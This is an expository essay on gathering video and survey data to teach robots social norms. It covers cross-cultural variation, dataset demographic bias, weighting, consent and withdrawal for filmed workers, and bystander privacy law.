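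The researchers also asked some participants what somebody who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly object to. People in very different societies largely agreed that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper in the cinema makes no sense. Societies differed in how much weight they gave each objection. The more individualistic ones were more tolerant of vulgar behaviour but less tolerant of behaviour that was inconsiderate or seemed to make no sense in its setting. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies have looser ones about laughing in the park. A developer therefore cannot adapt a machine to a new country by making it stricter or laxer about everything.

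These judgements also suggest that recording many situations matters more for teaching a machine what is inconsiderate or lacks sense than for teaching it what is vulgar. Only 9% of the variation in how vulgar people found something depended on anything beyond the behaviour itself, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. A machine may need only a few settings to learn that people find cursing coarse, but it has to learn setting by setting whether a phone call disturbs anyone.

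### How fast norms change

Twelve of the behaviours, in the same ten situations, had appeared in a survey that Michele Gelfand and colleagues ran between 2000 and 2003. Eriksson, Strimling and their collaborators compared the two surveys in 22 societies and found that norms had loosened overall by only an estimated 0.03 points. Some behaviours changed more, and in the same direction in nearly every society. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies, by 0.56 points on average, and listening to headphones in 21, by 0.48. Flirting had become less acceptable by 0.34 points and arguing by 0.31.

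The researchers had predicted that people would mind vulgar behaviour less than before, but found that they minded it slightly more. The researchers suggest that people have become more sensitive to giving offence. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) similarly found that, over 50 years, Americans had become less accepting of behaviour that imposes on bystanders by being loud or aggressive or by taking up space. But the raters in the 1970s were college students and the recent ones were a broader group, so this difference may explain some of the change.

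The rating for crying moved by less than 0.03 points a year if it changed at a steady rate, which two surveys cannot establish. At that pace, a good collection of ordinary norms should stay usable for several years. Norms about new technology are the likely exception. The earlier survey had no question about mobile phones, so these data cannot show how phone manners changed over the two decades in which smartphones arrived.

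### What the survey leaves out

The participants were a convenience sample of whoever the local researchers could reach. Their average age was 27. Students made up 55% of the sample and non-students 23.5%, and the rest had no recorded status. About 70% of those with a known status were therefore students. Only 61% of participants passed the attention check, and the pass rate differed widely between societies, but the main results held without those who failed.

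The researchers compared their participants' moral values with those in representative surveys. Across societies, the correlations were .72 for views on matters such as divorce and .81 for religious belief. They also found almost no difference in moral values between students and others. This is reassuring about values, but students and older people who agree about divorce could still disagree about using phones at the dinner table.

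The choice of behaviours may matter more than the choice of people. Everybody rated the same 15 behaviours, all of which are common nearly everywhere, so the survey could not capture rules that exist only in some places, such as taking off one's shoes at the door or passing food with the right hand. The finding that societies are similar is therefore well supported for laughing and eating, but may not extend to local customs. Data are also missing at the strict end, because the survey left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait, to comply with local ethics reviews. Some participants also rated how common each behaviour was, but the survey collected only about 377 of these ratings per combination worldwide, or roughly four per society. That is too few to compare societies, so the survey could miss large differences in behaviour between two societies with the same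 appropriateness ratings.

### Who appears in the recordings

No collection of video covers as many societies as the survey. The best-documented attempt is *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021), for which 14 teams lent head-mounted cameras to 931 people, who recorded 3,670 hours of daily life in 74 places across nine countries. Demographic details are available for 64% of the wearers, of whom 45% were women and 96 people were over 50. This was a big improvement on earlier collections of first-person video, which had relied largely on graduate students.

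Although the wearers came from nine countries, about two in five lived in the United States, based on totals from the individual site reports.

| Site | Wearers | Who they were and where they filmed |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 66 | People from 20 countries, three of them born in Saudi Arabia, all filming inside a university compound |
| Redmond, United States | 206 | Local residents in mock apartments and shops inside a company's laboratories |
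| Colombia | 77 | Members of one university, with their families and friends |
| Singapore | 40 | Mostly people in their twenties (31 of 40) |
| Rwanda | 14 | Craftspeople and daily workers in Kigali |

The choice of situations also leaned towards the United States, because Grauman and colleagues consulted an American government survey of how people spend their time to decide which activities count as daily life. They also acknowledge that wearers mostly lived in cities or college towns, that the pandemic led to a lot of footage of cooking and cleaning but little of public events, and that short battery life favoured the active parts of the day. The shortage of weddings, funerals and crowded buses is a serious loss for anyone collecting norms.

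Later collections are much larger, but it can be harder to find out who is in them. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, trained models on footage from 14,019 people who filmed themselves handling objects. They report 116 kinds of environment and 32,051 tasks, but their description of the data gives no country, age or gender. Contributions were also uneven. The median person supplied 19 clips (about half an hour), the busiest supplied 5,019 (about 131 hours), and the top 1%, about 140 people, account for 17% of all clips. This does little harm when the aim is to learn how dough folds, but in norm data the habits of those 140 people would count for far too much.

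At the other extreme, *TeleEgo* (2025) recruited five people to reflect "a representative slice of the general population". Even five carefully chosen people cannot do that. If a fifth of a population follows a different norm, a random group of five has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of including nobody who follows it. With 20 people, the chance falls to about 1%. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026) has 20 participants from 12 nationalities, but none is over 45. *Ego-1K* (2026) has five wearers and documents its diversity mainly by lighting, rooms, objects and clothing, which suits vision research but gives no information about manners.

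The two collections on walking and driving through crowds also come from few people and places. Karnan and colleagues recorded SCAND with four drivers around one university in Texas, and 13 walkers recorded MuSoHu in the Washington, D.C., area. The pedestrians they passed matter as much as the drivers, because those pedestrians decide how much room to leave. A delivery robot trained on both sets would learn how people in American crowds, many of them students, move around each other, but it might stop in a busy market in Hanoi.

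Even a careful audit of demographics can mislabel people. Ego-Exo4D, a related collection, filmed 740 people in 13 cities, but only some of them stated their own demographics. Crowd workers for *EgoPrivacy* (2025) labelled the others based on how they looked in the video. Such labels may not match how people see themselves, and they don't show where someone learned their manners.

### Where footage comes from and whose norms it shows

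The Saudi part of Ego4D shows how a country label can mislead. It was recorded on an international research campus, so a model trained on it would learn the manners of that campus. Those manners would suit a robot working there, but they are a poor guide to how a family in Riyadh receives guests.

When people are filmed in staged homes, the filming location is an even weaker guide to whose norms are recorded. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Objectways, a data company in Karur, southern India, that has fitted out one floor as an Ikea-style three-bedroom house. A woman there records herself chopping onions in a fake kitchen. Most of the clients who want recordings of housework are in the United States. The footage is shot in India with Western furniture, and the woman may be working in her own way or following instructions.

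Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy, an Objectways employee, told NPR that differences between countries matter even for a simple physical skill. Many people in India eat from stainless steel plates, which a robot can grip hard or drop without damaging them. The same pressure would smash the ceramic plates that many Americans use. The company therefore also pays Americans to film their own housework.

A family will notice if a robot smashes a plate. If it walks into an occupied bedroom to put away the laundry because it has learned that helpers may do so, they might only feel uneasy, and the Dutch diaries suggest that many people would not complain. Because such mistakes may go unreported, a collector has to note in advance where each recording took place, where the people in it have lived, which place any stage set imitates, and what instructions the people received.

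*VideoNorms* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, uses scripted American and Chinese TV shows because its creators lacked footage of natural interactions. A family dinner written for Chinese television may be a fair guide to what viewers think is proper, but it doesn't record how real families behave at dinner.

### How pooling hides a minority

Suppose a team pools 1,000 recordings of people helping at family meals. In 800 of them, from one community, the helper refills a guest's empty glass without asking. In the other 200, from a community where this would seem pushy, the helper waits for a request. If the system cannot tell the communities apart, its best single rule is to always refill the glass, which is right 80% of the time overall but always wrong in the second community.

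The 80% score doesn't show that all the errors affect the second community. A system that was wrong one time in five with every family would get the same score, but the team would fix it differently. A system that copied the two behaviours in proportion to how often each was recorded would score only 68% overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and would still be wrong for the second community four times out of five.

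Adding information about the family doesn't always help. Suppose the language spoken at the table indicates the right community with probability q. When it indicates the second community, waiting is the better choice only if 0.2q > 0.8(1 − q), or q > 0.8. If q is 0.75, then out of 1,000 families, the language indicates the second community for 150 who belong to it and 200 who don't. A system trained to be right as often as possible will then ignore the language and keep refilling every glass.

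The team can change this by counting each recording from the second community four times, so that both communities carry equal weight.

| What the system does | First community | Second community | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refills | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Copies both behaviours in proportion | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Has a cue with q = .75, no weighting | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Has the same cue, second community counted four times | 75% | 75% | 75% |
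| Has a cue with q = .9, no weighting | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Weighting lowers the overall score by five points but raises the second community's score from 0% to 75%. A team that looks only at the overall score would reject the change. Scoring each community separately would show the tradeoff, and the team could then consider having the robot ask before it pours, which might slightly annoy the first community but would offend neither.

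### Quotas and weights

With a quota, the team decides before recording how many people it needs from each group, then recruits until it has them. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* aimed for a reasonable balance of men and women, people above and below 40, liberals and conservatives, and people with and without a college education. It came close on most, though only 38% of participants were over 40. Quotas can apply to situations too. The British team in Ego4D asked each wearer for at least two hours across four activities and capped the time for each activity, for example at 30 minutes for driving and 90 minutes for cooking.

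The number of participants needed rises quickly when quotas cover combinations of traits. On the Porto ward, two genders, three age groups, three first languages and four roles make 72 combinations, so five people in each would mean recruiting 360. Separate quotas for each trait need far fewer people, but a sample could meet them even if all the older participants were women and all the doctors were young men. Neither kind of quota helps with a trait that nobody thought of. For example, the American survey recruited through an online panel, so it included only people who join such panels.

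Weighting takes less work because it happens after recording, but it makes the recordings less informative. A standard formula for the effective number of recordings is (Σw)² ÷ Σw², where w is the weight of each recording. In the glasses example, 800 recordings with weight 1 and 200 with weight 4 give 1,600² ÷ 4,000, so the 1,000 recordings provide only as much information as 640 equally weighted ones.

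Large weights also magnify the quirks of a few people. If someone reweighted Ego4D so that each of its nine countries counted equally, each of the 14 wearers in Rwanda would count as more than seven people, and the habits of a few craftspeople in Kigali would be treated as those of the whole country. Weighting also can't represent a group that is missing from the data. It works best when a few people supply too much data, because capping the hours from any one person takes little effort and requires no knowledge of their background.

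A dataset described as "balanced" may still over-represent some types of scene. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) names geographic and domain narrowness as the most pervasive bias in egocentric datasets and lists balanced training mixtures among the remedies. But the balanced ordering that Dong and colleagues used keeps each type of scene at its share of the original footage, so it preserves any imbalance in that footage. This is sensible for their experiment, which compares smaller and larger amounts of the same mixture.

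### Separate models and local collection

A developer can also train a separate model for each community. In the example, the system would then behave correctly for everybody, provided that it could identify whose house it was in. But the second model would have only 200 recordings to learn from, even for behaviour that the two communities share. Since the Global Study found that societies agree on most of what it measured, it makes more sense to train one model on all the recordings and then adjust it with local ones.

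The harder problem is deciding who belongs to which community. *VideoNorms* had to treat the United States and China as one culture each for lack of data, and it cautions against inferring an individual's traits from national averages. A robot that chose its manners by a person's nationality or appearance would make this mistake, and many households have more than one set of norms. It would be better for people to tell the machine which norms they want, as Bostock's contest entry proposed with its personal datasets. Current models follow stated rules well, so recordings can be kept for the norms that people cannot easily put into words.

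Communities can also do the collecting themselves. Local people know which situations matter and can spot a question that makes no sense where they live. The organisers of the Global Study asked their collaborators to report any behaviour or situation that was irrelevant in their society, and offered some funding to those in poorer countries. In Ego4D, the team in Kigali deliberately recorded tasks as people there do them, such as washing laundry by hand, which an outside team working from a list based on American time use might have missed.

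Collecting through many local teams takes coordination and makes the data less consistent. Ego4D took its 14 teams two years. Some sites asked wearers for their ethnic group, others asked for their country of birth or nationality, and Minnesota has no such data, which makes the sites hard to compare. Recording time also varied, and individual wearers at the Italian site contributed between six and a half minutes and more than fifteen hours. Local collectors also tend to recruit people they know. The Italian team began with the relatives, friends and acquaintances of students and staff. This favours people with connections to the university, but it need not produce a sample of academics, since the team's 57 wearers came from 24 occupational backgrounds.

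### People whom cameras rarely reach

Some people will be missing from the recordings no matter who collects them. Ego4D's team in Atlanta accepted only people aged 18 to 64 who were not at high risk from COVID-19, and the project told wearers to avoid filming sensitive places and activities. Those decisions were responsible, but they exclude many of the people and moments that a hospital robot would have to deal with. Patients on oxygen, people with dementia, night cleaners and anyone who objects to cameras are unlikely to answer an advertisement for camera wearers, so quotas for them may go unfilled.

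For these groups, the team can use methods that need no camera. Interviewers for the Global Study questioned some participants in Benin and Mauritius face to face, and the survey could cover funerals, where filming would be offensive. Interviews cost more per person than an online form and lose the details of distance and timing that justified recording. To recover some of that detail on the Porto ward, a researcher could move the robot slowly towards a willing patient's bed until the patient says stop, then measure the gap with a tape. Testing twenty patients would take an afternoon or two and show the team how close the robot may come to people who could never have worn a camera.

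## Getting consent from the people who are recorded

Everyone a team wants to record has to agree first, whether they will wear a camera, steer a robot or correct one. In 2026, companies filmed many people who had not meaningfully agreed, and reporters who interviewed them documented what went wrong. The same failures would also spoil data on social norms, because people who feel spied on stop behaving as they usually do.

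### What a person has to know before agreeing

Consent is valid only if people know what the recording is for, who will get it and what may happen to it later. They must also be able to refuse without losing anything, and to withdraw after agreeing.

A consent request that gives its purpose only as "training AI" is too vague. Objectways, a data company in Karur, works on both a humanoid robot for household chores and a device that describes blind people's surroundings to them, according to The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026). Someone might gladly film for the device but not want to help train the robot.

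The buyers are often several steps away from the person filming. Dawn reports that one Objectways subcontractor has 2,000 contributors and supplies recordings to about a dozen larger data firms. In the United States, the delivery company DoorDash pays couriers to film chores such as loading a dishwasher, and uses the footage to evaluate its own AI models and those of partner companies (Lung, 2026, *DoorDash's New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers*). A team cannot list every future buyer, but it can name the current ones and rule out some others, such as the wearer's employer.

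People who give corrections need the same information. A nurse who presses a robot's stop button may not realise that she is supplying training data. If the log records who corrected whom, as it should, it will show after a few months how often she objects and to what. She needs to know beforehand whether her manager can read the log.

### Factories where the management agreed

At the Texworth textile factory in Karur, Shoba Kirubakaran was packing aprons when three men came round with cameras and smart glasses. She told NPR it was the third time she had had to wear a camera. She learned from the reporter that the footage would help train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

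Workers near Delhi were given false explanations for why they were being recorded. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 workers at two garment factories, which had staff wear head cameras for two weeks in March and April. At the smaller factory, Pearl Apparel, personnel staff told tailors that clients would see the quality of their work and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. A personnel manager there said senior management had not explained the cameras' purpose, so staff told workers they were for training future colleagues. Some tailors pried the cameras open, played the memory cards on their phones and found that the cameras had recorded everything they said. One woman took hers off because it hurt her head, and her supervisor kept asking her to put it back on.

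The cameras came from Egolab.AI, a start-up that promised in its sales pitch that workers "opt in voluntarily" and could withdraw at any time. Workers at the larger factory, Pearl Global, told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, aloud or in writing. Egolab's head of business operations replied that the company had taken consent "in our own way" and did not elaborate. Neither factory's owner answered the reporters' questions.

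Egolab offered factories free reports on how workers spent their time. A sample report attributed 51% of idle time to socialising and noted that people had gathered near the wearer of one camera. GoodElectronics, summarising a Guardian investigation, reports that other factories received payment while workers got nothing extra, and that the filming companies said they had management's permission. A manager's permission to film in the building does not amount to consent from the people at the sewing machines.

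The workers' distrust also damaged the footage. One worker told Scroll that they could not talk to their spouse or wander around with the camera on, and sometimes switched it off. Others kept taking their cameras off to make the recordings useless, and a manager at Pearl Apparel said that nobody wore one for the full eight hours. A robot learning to sew would lose some hours of stitching, but the gaps matter more for teaching manners because they remove the chats and breaks in which people show them. A robot trained on the remaining footage might wrongly learn that colleagues in a garment factory hardly speak.

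### People who filmed for pay

Market vendors in Bengaluru were better informed. Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company, recruited them in May to wear iPhones on headbands while they sold groceries or sewed. They told The News Minute that its representatives had said the footage would train robots, and several had heard that the robots might one day do their jobs. Sushmitha, a tailor who agreed anyway, said, "Doesn't feel okay. But we are getting paid for it now."

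But the vendors had nothing in writing, so they could not prove what they had been promised. The pay began at 300 rupees an hour and fell to 200 within days, without warning. Instawork replied that rates vary with time and location and that all contributors review them before accepting work. The vendors remembered it differently. Instawork could evidently put terms in writing, since it advertised indoor filming jobs at a fixed 25,000 rupees a month, with training and a supervisor.

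Pronto, an Indian home-services start-up, ran a pilot in which domestic workers wore cameras in customers' homes. When critics objected, the company replied that it filmed only for customers who had opted in and who confirmed this before every booking, The Federal reports. That is a good rule for customers, but workers also need to be able to refuse each time without losing the booking. India's technology ministry is examining how Pronto collects its data, according to the Human Rights Research Center.

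Many collectors in China applied for the job, so they at least knew what it was. The Standard reports that each robot at a large training centre in Beijing has its own trainer. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots How to Do* (Hu, 2026) describes a data company where nearly 60% of the roughly 100 collectors are stay-at-home mothers who work part-time and earn 3,000 to 4,000 yuan (442 to 590 dollars) a month. A former delivery rider at another company usually makes 6,000 to 7,000 yuan filming himself full-time, and considers it a good job for a small Chinese city.

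Chinese factory workers are probably in a weaker position. Two data suppliers in Guangdong told Rest of World, in a report that Scroll republished, that they were equipping workers in dozens of factories with head cameras and wrist sensors. One supplier, Carson Lin, pays the factories and tells their owners that the trained robots will one day work there. Some owners hesitated because the equipment might slow production. It is unclear from the report whether the workers could refuse, or whether they were also told that the robots would one day work there.

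Hourly pay varied widely. The dollar figures below assume 95 rupees to the dollar and 26 working days a month, with nine-hour days in Karur and eight-hour days near Delhi.

| Who wore the camera | Pay while filming | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Packer in Karur | Wage of $90 a month | about 0.40 |
| Tailor near Delhi | Wage of 15,108 rupees a month, later 18,500, and a carton of mango drink | about 0.75, later 0.95 |
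| Vendor in Bengaluru | 300 rupees an hour, later 200 | about 3.15, later 2.10 |
| Housewife in India filming chores | 250 rupees an hour | about 2.60 |
| Mother in Shandong filming chores | 20 yuan an hour | about 3 |

### How a reviewed study asks

American rules require an ethics board, a committee that reviews studies of people, to approve federally funded research on people before it starts. A company filming at its own expense usually doesn't need this approval. Ego4D, a collection of first-person video from nine countries, published the standards its teams worked to. The teams followed roughly the same procedure, though the details differed between sites.

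1. The team submitted its plan to an independent ethics committee where its institution required one. Someone with no stake in the footage could then object before any camera went out. In the garment factories, the decision lay with a camera company and a management that both stood to gain.
2. The team explained the project to the wearers, answered their questions and obtained their consent. The personnel staff at Pearl Apparel could not have done this, because nobody had told them what the cameras were for.
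3. Wearers could stop at any time. The tailors near Delhi could stop only by defying their supervisors.
4. Wearers could watch their own footage and remove parts of it. The tailors had to break into the cameras to see theirs.
5. The team removed identifying details where necessary, and outside researchers had to sign a licence before they could download the videos.

Letting people cut their own footage can make norm data less useful, since they will probably remove the moments when they were rude or somebody told them off. The team can ask them to note the length and type of each cut, such as "argument, two minutes", so that it at least knows what is missing.

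Ethics boards are also wary of bosses who recruit their own staff for a study, because an employee may be afraid to refuse. On the hospital ward in Porto, an outside researcher should therefore invite the nurses, and the head nurse should not find out who declined.

Review does not solve the problem of later uses. American rules require researchers who collect identifiable information to tell participants whether they might remove the identifying details and then reuse the information in other studies without asking again. This warns people that there may be other uses, but they still cannot know what those uses will be. A stricter team would ask participants again before using the recordings for anything the consent form did not mention.

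### What withdrawal can undo

Withdrawing can mean that the filming stops, that the team deletes the files, or that a machine loses what it learned from them. A promise that people can withdraw at any time leaves it unclear which of these will happen. American guidance allows researchers to keep and analyse whatever they collected before a participant left, so even in a reviewed study, withdrawal may only prevent further recording.

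Deleting the original files is simple if the team can find them. Egolab's staff wrote down each camera's serial number next to the worker's factory ID, so they could probably identify any one person's clips. A team that strips the names from its files should keep a separate, locked list linking people to recordings for as long as it offers deletion. When a team deletes a recording, it also has to delete the backups, transcripts and labels.

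Deleting a correction can make the data worse. Suppose a nurse stops the robot from entering a room, then withdraws consent, and the team deletes the correction but keeps the robot's recording. The robot now appears to have entered without anyone objecting, and a system that treats silence as approval will learn that the robot did well. The team should delete the whole episode or mark the reaction as unknown.

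Copies that have already been sold are harder to recall. If each of a dozen buyers has a 90% chance of honouring a deletion request, the chance that all of them do is 28% (0.9¹²). Once a recording is published online, recalling it is practically impossible. Build AI, the American company that later bought Egolab, put 100,000 hours of first-person video online in December 2025, and anyone who downloaded it may still have a copy.

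A trained model usually contains no clips to delete. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers a little for each example, and nobody can simply subtract one person's share. The surest remedy is to train the model again without that person's recordings, which is expensive. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a method that reduces the amount of retraining. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. When somebody withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used their recordings. If five people withdraw in a month, the developer has to retrain an average of 4.5 of the 20 models (20 × (1 − 0.95⁵)). With 30 withdrawals, the average rises to nearly 16, which eliminates most of the saving. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the recordings, which is a serious drawback for rare norms.

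Regulators can force a company to go further. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos, after accusing it of misleading those users. But few people who film themselves to train robots can count on a regulator to step in.

Instawork told The News Minute that anyone who films for it can leave and ask it to erase their recordings, in line with the law. The vendors the reporters interviewed did not know this. Instawork's statement also didn't cover buyers' copies or trained models. An honest contract would give dates, for example by promising to delete everything on request for 30 days after filming. After that, the team would delete its own copies on request and tell buyers to do the same. The contract would also make clear that the team cannot remove anything from models already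 trained.

### Ordinary work or exploitation

The people who film themselves at home make the best case that this is ordinary work. A 25-year-old Indian housewife, who films herself slicing mangoes, asked in Hürriyet Daily News who else would pay her 250 rupees an hour for housework. One mother Hu interviewed likes earning money while looking after her children. Even the vendors' reduced rate was more than five times what Kirubakaran earned per hour in Karur, and the vendors could keep serving customers while they filmed.

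Pay per hour of filming can overstate what people earn per hour of work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many remote data workers in Europe and the United States receive nothing for training, meetings or breaks. If somebody films for four hours at 250 rupees an hour, isn't paid for one of those hours because the footage is rejected, and spends another hour setting up, they earn 150 rupees per hour of work. The sellers also keep most of the price. The mother in Shandong gets 20 yuan for an hour of filming, while an hour of such footage sells for 100 to 300 yuan. The seller has to cover equipment, checking and rejected clips out of the difference.

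Clifton Rosario, a vice president of the All India Central Council of Trade Unions, argues that the vendors' agreement does not make the arrangement legitimate. He cites a 1982 ruling by India's Supreme Court that poverty can amount to force. But that case concerned people who were paid less than the minimum wage, and the vendors' 200 rupees an hour was over twice what the tailors near Delhi earned after the minimum wage there rose. If poverty alone invalidated consent, poor people could not validly accept any job, and turning them away would not make them richer. Rosario's demand for a written contract and full disclosure is much stronger, because both would protect the vendors without taking away their work.

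In the factory cases, by contrast, Kirubakaran and the tailors could not easily refuse, were given no truthful explanation, and apparently earned nothing extra for footage that other people sold. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute called this exploitation when speaking to NPR, which seems fair even if no robot ever takes their jobs.

Whether robots will do so is uncertain. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, expects robots to cost more than human labour in India and says his Indian clients want them for jobs they cannot fill, such as tapping rubber trees. Kapoor also thinks people are cheaper there. But Pearl Global sews for foreign brands, and it could lose those orders to factories abroad that use robots.

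Individual consent does not deal with this worry well, because each person can have a good reason to accept an offer that harms them all if everyone accepts. Suppose 10,000 tailors can each earn 7,500 rupees by filming their work. If they all do, the resulting robots give each tailor a 10% chance of losing 100,000 rupees in wages. That is an expected loss of 10,000 rupees, so each tailor is 2,500 rupees worse off on average. But a tailor who refuses alone gives up 7,500 rupees and reduces her expected loss by only about one rupee, since the other 9,999 recordings are enough to train the robots.

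Kapoor therefore told Scroll that workers need collective rights over such data. A union could negotiate a higher price, a share of later sales or a promise about jobs. It would have less power to stop the robots, because the company could film somewhere else. On the Porto ward, the team could consult staff representatives before asking anyone individually, and the hospital could promise in writing not to use the recordings to cut jobs.

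Some organisations try to offer better terms from the start. Karya, an Indian non-profit, pays people in low-income communities for data work and aims to avoid what one of its leaders described to Marketplace as a "race to the bottom". But an ethical reputation alone is weak evidence that workers are treated well. According to TIME, the outsourcing company Sama also marketed itself as an ethical way out of poverty, while many of its workers in Kenya said the material they handled had traumatised them.

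### A consent form in outline

A consent form for nurses on the Porto ward could fit on two pages. Each participant should get a copy in their own language, with separate boxes to tick for video, sound, corrections and sale of the data to other companies.

1. **Purpose.** "We are recording how staff behave around patients and each other, so that a robot that delivers meals can learn to behave acceptably." The form also names any part of the participant's present job that the robot may take over.
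2. **What we record.** It lists video, sound, position and every correction given to the robot, and explains how to switch the camera off.
3. **Who gets it.** It names the current recipients and rules out use by managers to assess staff. The team will ask again before any new use.
4. **Pay.** The rate covers set-up, training and rejected clips, and cannot fall without a new agreement.
5. **Refusing.** Saying no affects neither shifts nor wages, and the head nurse will not learn who did.
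6. **Checking.** Participants have 14 days to watch their recordings and cut anything they like.
7. **Withdrawing.** It states what the team will delete, by when, and what it can no longer delete after a sale or after training.
8. **Complaints.** It gives the name and telephone number of someone outside the team.

A signed consent form does not prove that a participant understood the recording or felt free to refuse it. A week into filming, the team should ask participants what the recordings are for. If several don't know, or think that the hospital is measuring how hard they work, their consent was not informed. The team should also be suspicious if nobody refuses. If one nurse in ten would normally decline, the chance that 40 in a row would freely agree is about 1.5%, so unanimous agreement suggests that some felt they had no choice.

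It is also a warning sign if wearers leave their cameras off after toilet breaks or fall silent when they put them on. The team can test whether withdrawal works by having a colleague enrol under a made-up name, record for an hour and then ask for deletion. If the files are still on the server after the deadline, the team should stop filming until it can delete recordings on time. If people did not understand what they had agreed to, the team should ask them again and delete the recordings of anyone who now says no.

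## Protecting bystanders and private information

A consent form signed by the person wearing the camera does not cover bystanders, the people who appear in a recording without having agreed to take part. A team that records manual skills can mostly avoid bystanders, because people can film themselves folding towels in an empty room. But social norms concern how people treat each other, so a recording of somebody interrupting, apologising or giving up a chair has to include someone else, who may be a child, a dinner guest or a patient.

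Blurring also removes more useful information from norm data, where a face may hold the only sign that somebody minded. In *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a collection of workplace video for training robots, the faces are not needed, and the worry is that too much blurring will cover the hands or the object they are holding.

Suppose a data company pays Ana to wear camera glasses, and she keeps them on at a friend's dinner. The friend's father mentions a blood test result. He frowns when somebody answers a phone at the table, and a parent says "enough" to a nine-year-old who is kicking the table leg. The company wants the frown and the "enough" as examples of social norms, but the same recording includes the blood test result.

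### Why hearing something is not permission to sell it

The blood test was still private even though everyone at the table heard about it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. Nissenbaum holds that information should flow as the norms of its setting allow. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared.

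| | At the dinner | In the sold recording |
|---|---|---|
| About | The father | The father |
| Sender | The father | Ana, then the data company |
| Receiver | Family and friends | Robot makers and their annotators |
| Kind | A test result | The result, with his face, voice and home |
| Terms | In confidence | For money, with reuse by the buyer |

Only the first row stays the same. The father agreed to the left-hand column by speaking, and nobody asked him about the right-hand one.

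A common objection is that the theory favours whatever people are used to. If camera glasses became ordinary, selling recordings of dinners might become ordinary too, and would then seem acceptable under the theory. Nissenbaum replies that a new flow of information must also serve the purposes of its setting. Selling the recording does nothing for the dinner, and guests who have to watch their words will have a worse time. The hospital ward in Porto is a harder case. A ward exists to care for patients, and a robot trained on its recordings might care for later patients better. That is a reasonable argument for using the recordings inside the hospital, but not for selling them to a maker of household robots.

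### The law on a dinner filmed by a guest

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, but exempts what people do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The EU's highest court interpreted the same exemption, in an earlier law, in *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014). Ryneš had put up a camera after repeated attacks on the family home, and it also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The footage helped identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording. The court held that the exemption must be read narrowly and does not apply to a camera that covers even part of a public space. Ryneš could still argue that protecting the house was a legitimate interest.

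That ruling does not decide Ana's case, because her dinner took place in a private home, but she was paid, which probably rules out the exemption. The GDPR's Recital 18 limits the exemption to activities with no professional or commercial connection. The *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, applies this limit to camera glasses. A wearer who shares a video only with a friend is exempt, but one who films for professional purposes is not. How far the exemption reaches in public is disputed. The law firm Noerr argues in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* that filming a graduation or a school performance is socially accepted and stays exempt if nobody publishes the video.

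Without the exemption, the company needs a lawful basis. It can ask everyone at the table for consent, with a parent deciding for the child. It can also claim a legitimate interest, but must weigh that against the interests of the people filmed, especially children. That claim looks weak here because guests do not expect a friend's glasses to supply footage to a robot maker, and asking them would have been easy.

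The blood test needs stronger grounds because health is one of the GDPR's special categories, along with religion, political opinions and sex life. A company can generally use such data only with explicit consent or under a narrow exception. Video of a face does not automatically belong to these categories, but it does once software processes the face to identify someone. The company also cannot leave it to Ana to inform the guests. The EDPB states that makers and service providers who decide how the data is used should not leave their own duties to wearers.

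These rules may loosen. On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on a set of amendments (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council kept the existing definition of personal data, which the European Commission had wanted to narrow, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But its text would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for training AI, and it drops an unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed, as Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*.

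The campaign group noyb, which opposes the change, argues in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026) that the Council's text gives a general permission to use personal data "in the context of AI". The text still refers to the existing right to object in specific cases. The European Parliament had not settled its position when the Council announced its own, so none of this was law yet. A Dutch court is due to rule by 24 December on a request that would, among other things, bar Meta from training AI on smart-glasses recordings of people in the Netherlands.

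If the dinner takes place in Chicago, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act applies to scans of face geometry and to voiceprints, but not to photographs, so filming alone may be outside the Act. However, a team might well use software that measures the guests' faces or voices to tell them apart and record who corrects whom. In that case, the company must first get a written release from each guest, and it may not sell the measurements even with a release. Guests can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as one breach.

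Separate laws cover sound recording. American federal law lets Ana record a conversation she takes part in. If she leaves the glasses running on the table while she goes to the bathroom, that permission no longer applies, because she isn't taking part and nobody in the conversation has consented. California is one of about a dozen states that require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Illinois also requires it when the recording is secret, and it is arguable whether a small light on a pair of glasses makes a recording open. Portugal's criminal code makes it an offence to record words not meant for the public without the speaker's consent, even if they are addressed to the person recording. Recording sound on the Porto ward therefore requires the consent of patients and visitors as well as staff.

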